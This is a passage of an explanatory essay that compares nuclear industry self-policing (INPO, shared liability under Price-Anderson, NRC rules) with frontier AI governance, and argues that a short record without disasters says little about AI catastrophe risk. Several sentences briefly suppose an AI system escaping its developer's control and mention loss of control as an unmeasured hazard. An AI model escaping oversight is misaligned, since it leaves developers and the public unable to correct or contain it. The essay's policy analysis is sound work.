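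Joseph Rees called his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a failure by one operator threatened them all. The threat was partly financial. Reddy, in an essay on liability for AI, explains that if a major accident at any plant exhausted the private insurance, the Price-Anderson Act required every reactor owner to contribute. Devanney, who is mostly critical of the NRC, thinks INPO's inspectors are far better than the NRC's, and calls the shared liability a "suicide pact".

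Suppose a hundred plant owners each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that costs $10 billion. If each pays for its own accidents, its expected cost is $10 million a year. If they split every bill equally, each owner's expected cost is still $10 million, but $9.9 million of it comes from accidents at other owners' plants. Each owner then has a strong reason to inspect the others, but less financial reason to be careful itself, because the others would pay most of its bill. Sharing liability without inspections could therefore make safety worse.

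INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney writes that a plant without it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* quotes a report that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member and that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since. The NRC tightened its own rules at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to INPO. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported in April that several reactor startups were balking at membership, although TerraPower joined in July.

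Bhardwaj thinks AI companies, like nuclear utilities, are hostages of one another, and that the nuclear industry offers them a blueprint. But he partly means that AI companies are in a race, where one reckless company makes the others feel they have to follow. Utilities after 1979 had the opposite incentive, to rein in the worst operator. They also didn't compete for customers, so an engineer could explain a mistake to another utility without helping a rival. When an AI company has an accident, its competitors may gain customers, as long as the public doesn't blame the whole industry.

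AI developers cooperate on safety through the Frontier Model Forum. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* compares it with the industry bodies in aviation and nuclear power, and argues that voluntary initiatives can make good use of companies' expertise. But the AI industry has no body with the leverage of INPO, the nuclear industry's safety organization. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump said the companies in the White House accord would be "policing each other". Under the accord, though, each company works with an outside auditor rather than being inspected by its rivals, and no insurer is prepared to drop a company that fails.

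The SAFE AI Act's liability rule wouldn't supply that leverage either, because it makes each developer pay only for harm caused by its own models. Congress would have to make developers share the cost of one another's accidents. Even then, a single company that stayed out of the arrangement could undo much of the benefit, since one dangerous model might be enough to cause a disaster.

INPO was also backed by a regulator, whereas AI companies are trying self-regulation first. Claims Journal (2010) reported that when a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the commission's co-chairman insisted that it would supplement strong federal regulation.

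### Judging rules without a record of harm

Critics can call reactor rules excessive because reactors have a long record. They have killed very few people for the electricity they produce, even on pessimistic assumptions about Chernobyl. Frontier AI has no record of that kind, and a short run without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming. If the chance of a disaster is the same every year, the highest chance that a clean record of n years leaves open, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is:

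highest yearly chance = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

About a hundred American reactors have run for over 40 years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. That is roughly 4,000 reactor-years, which rules out a yearly meltdown risk above about 1 in 1,300 per reactor. Four years without an AI catastrophe, counting from the release of ChatGPT, rule out only a yearly risk above 53 percent. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, so we can learn almost nothing about it from the clean record. The record is even weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

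Reactor regulators can also measure the hazard they regulate. In POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026), the NRC's chairman defends removing ALARA, the principle that doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", by saying that clear, graded dose thresholds will replace vague expectations. Scientists still disagree about the effects of small doses, but they can measure those doses in millirem. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over an AI system, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of more capable AI. Regulators can't set a threshold for either until there is an agreed measure.

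People also disagree about how bad the worst case is. The coalition that wrote to the Senate sees "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", while Pethokoukis considers most public worries about AI unfounded. A reactor can release no more radioactive material than its core contains, but nobody knows of a similar limit on the harm an AI system could do once it has escaped its developer's control.

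Resources uses an argument that the economist Martin Weitzman made about climate change. He argued that governments should act against a plausible, irreversible catastrophe even if it is unlikely. This is a good reason to pay for some protection, but it doesn't determine how much. Applied without limit, it would justify almost any restriction on a technology whose worst case nobody can rule out, including ones that kept useful medicines from people who needed them.

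Reactors have a good safety record partly because of regulation. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes their safe operation to decades of trial and error, training, shared information and oversight. Low death rates therefore don't show how many people reactors would have killed under much lighter rules, though they suggest that tightening the rules further would save few lives.

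AI regulators today are closer to the AEC's position in 1970 than to the NRC's in 2026. Some of the rules the AEC and NRC adopted after 1970 now look far too expensive for the harm they prevented, but it took decades of running reactors to learn that.
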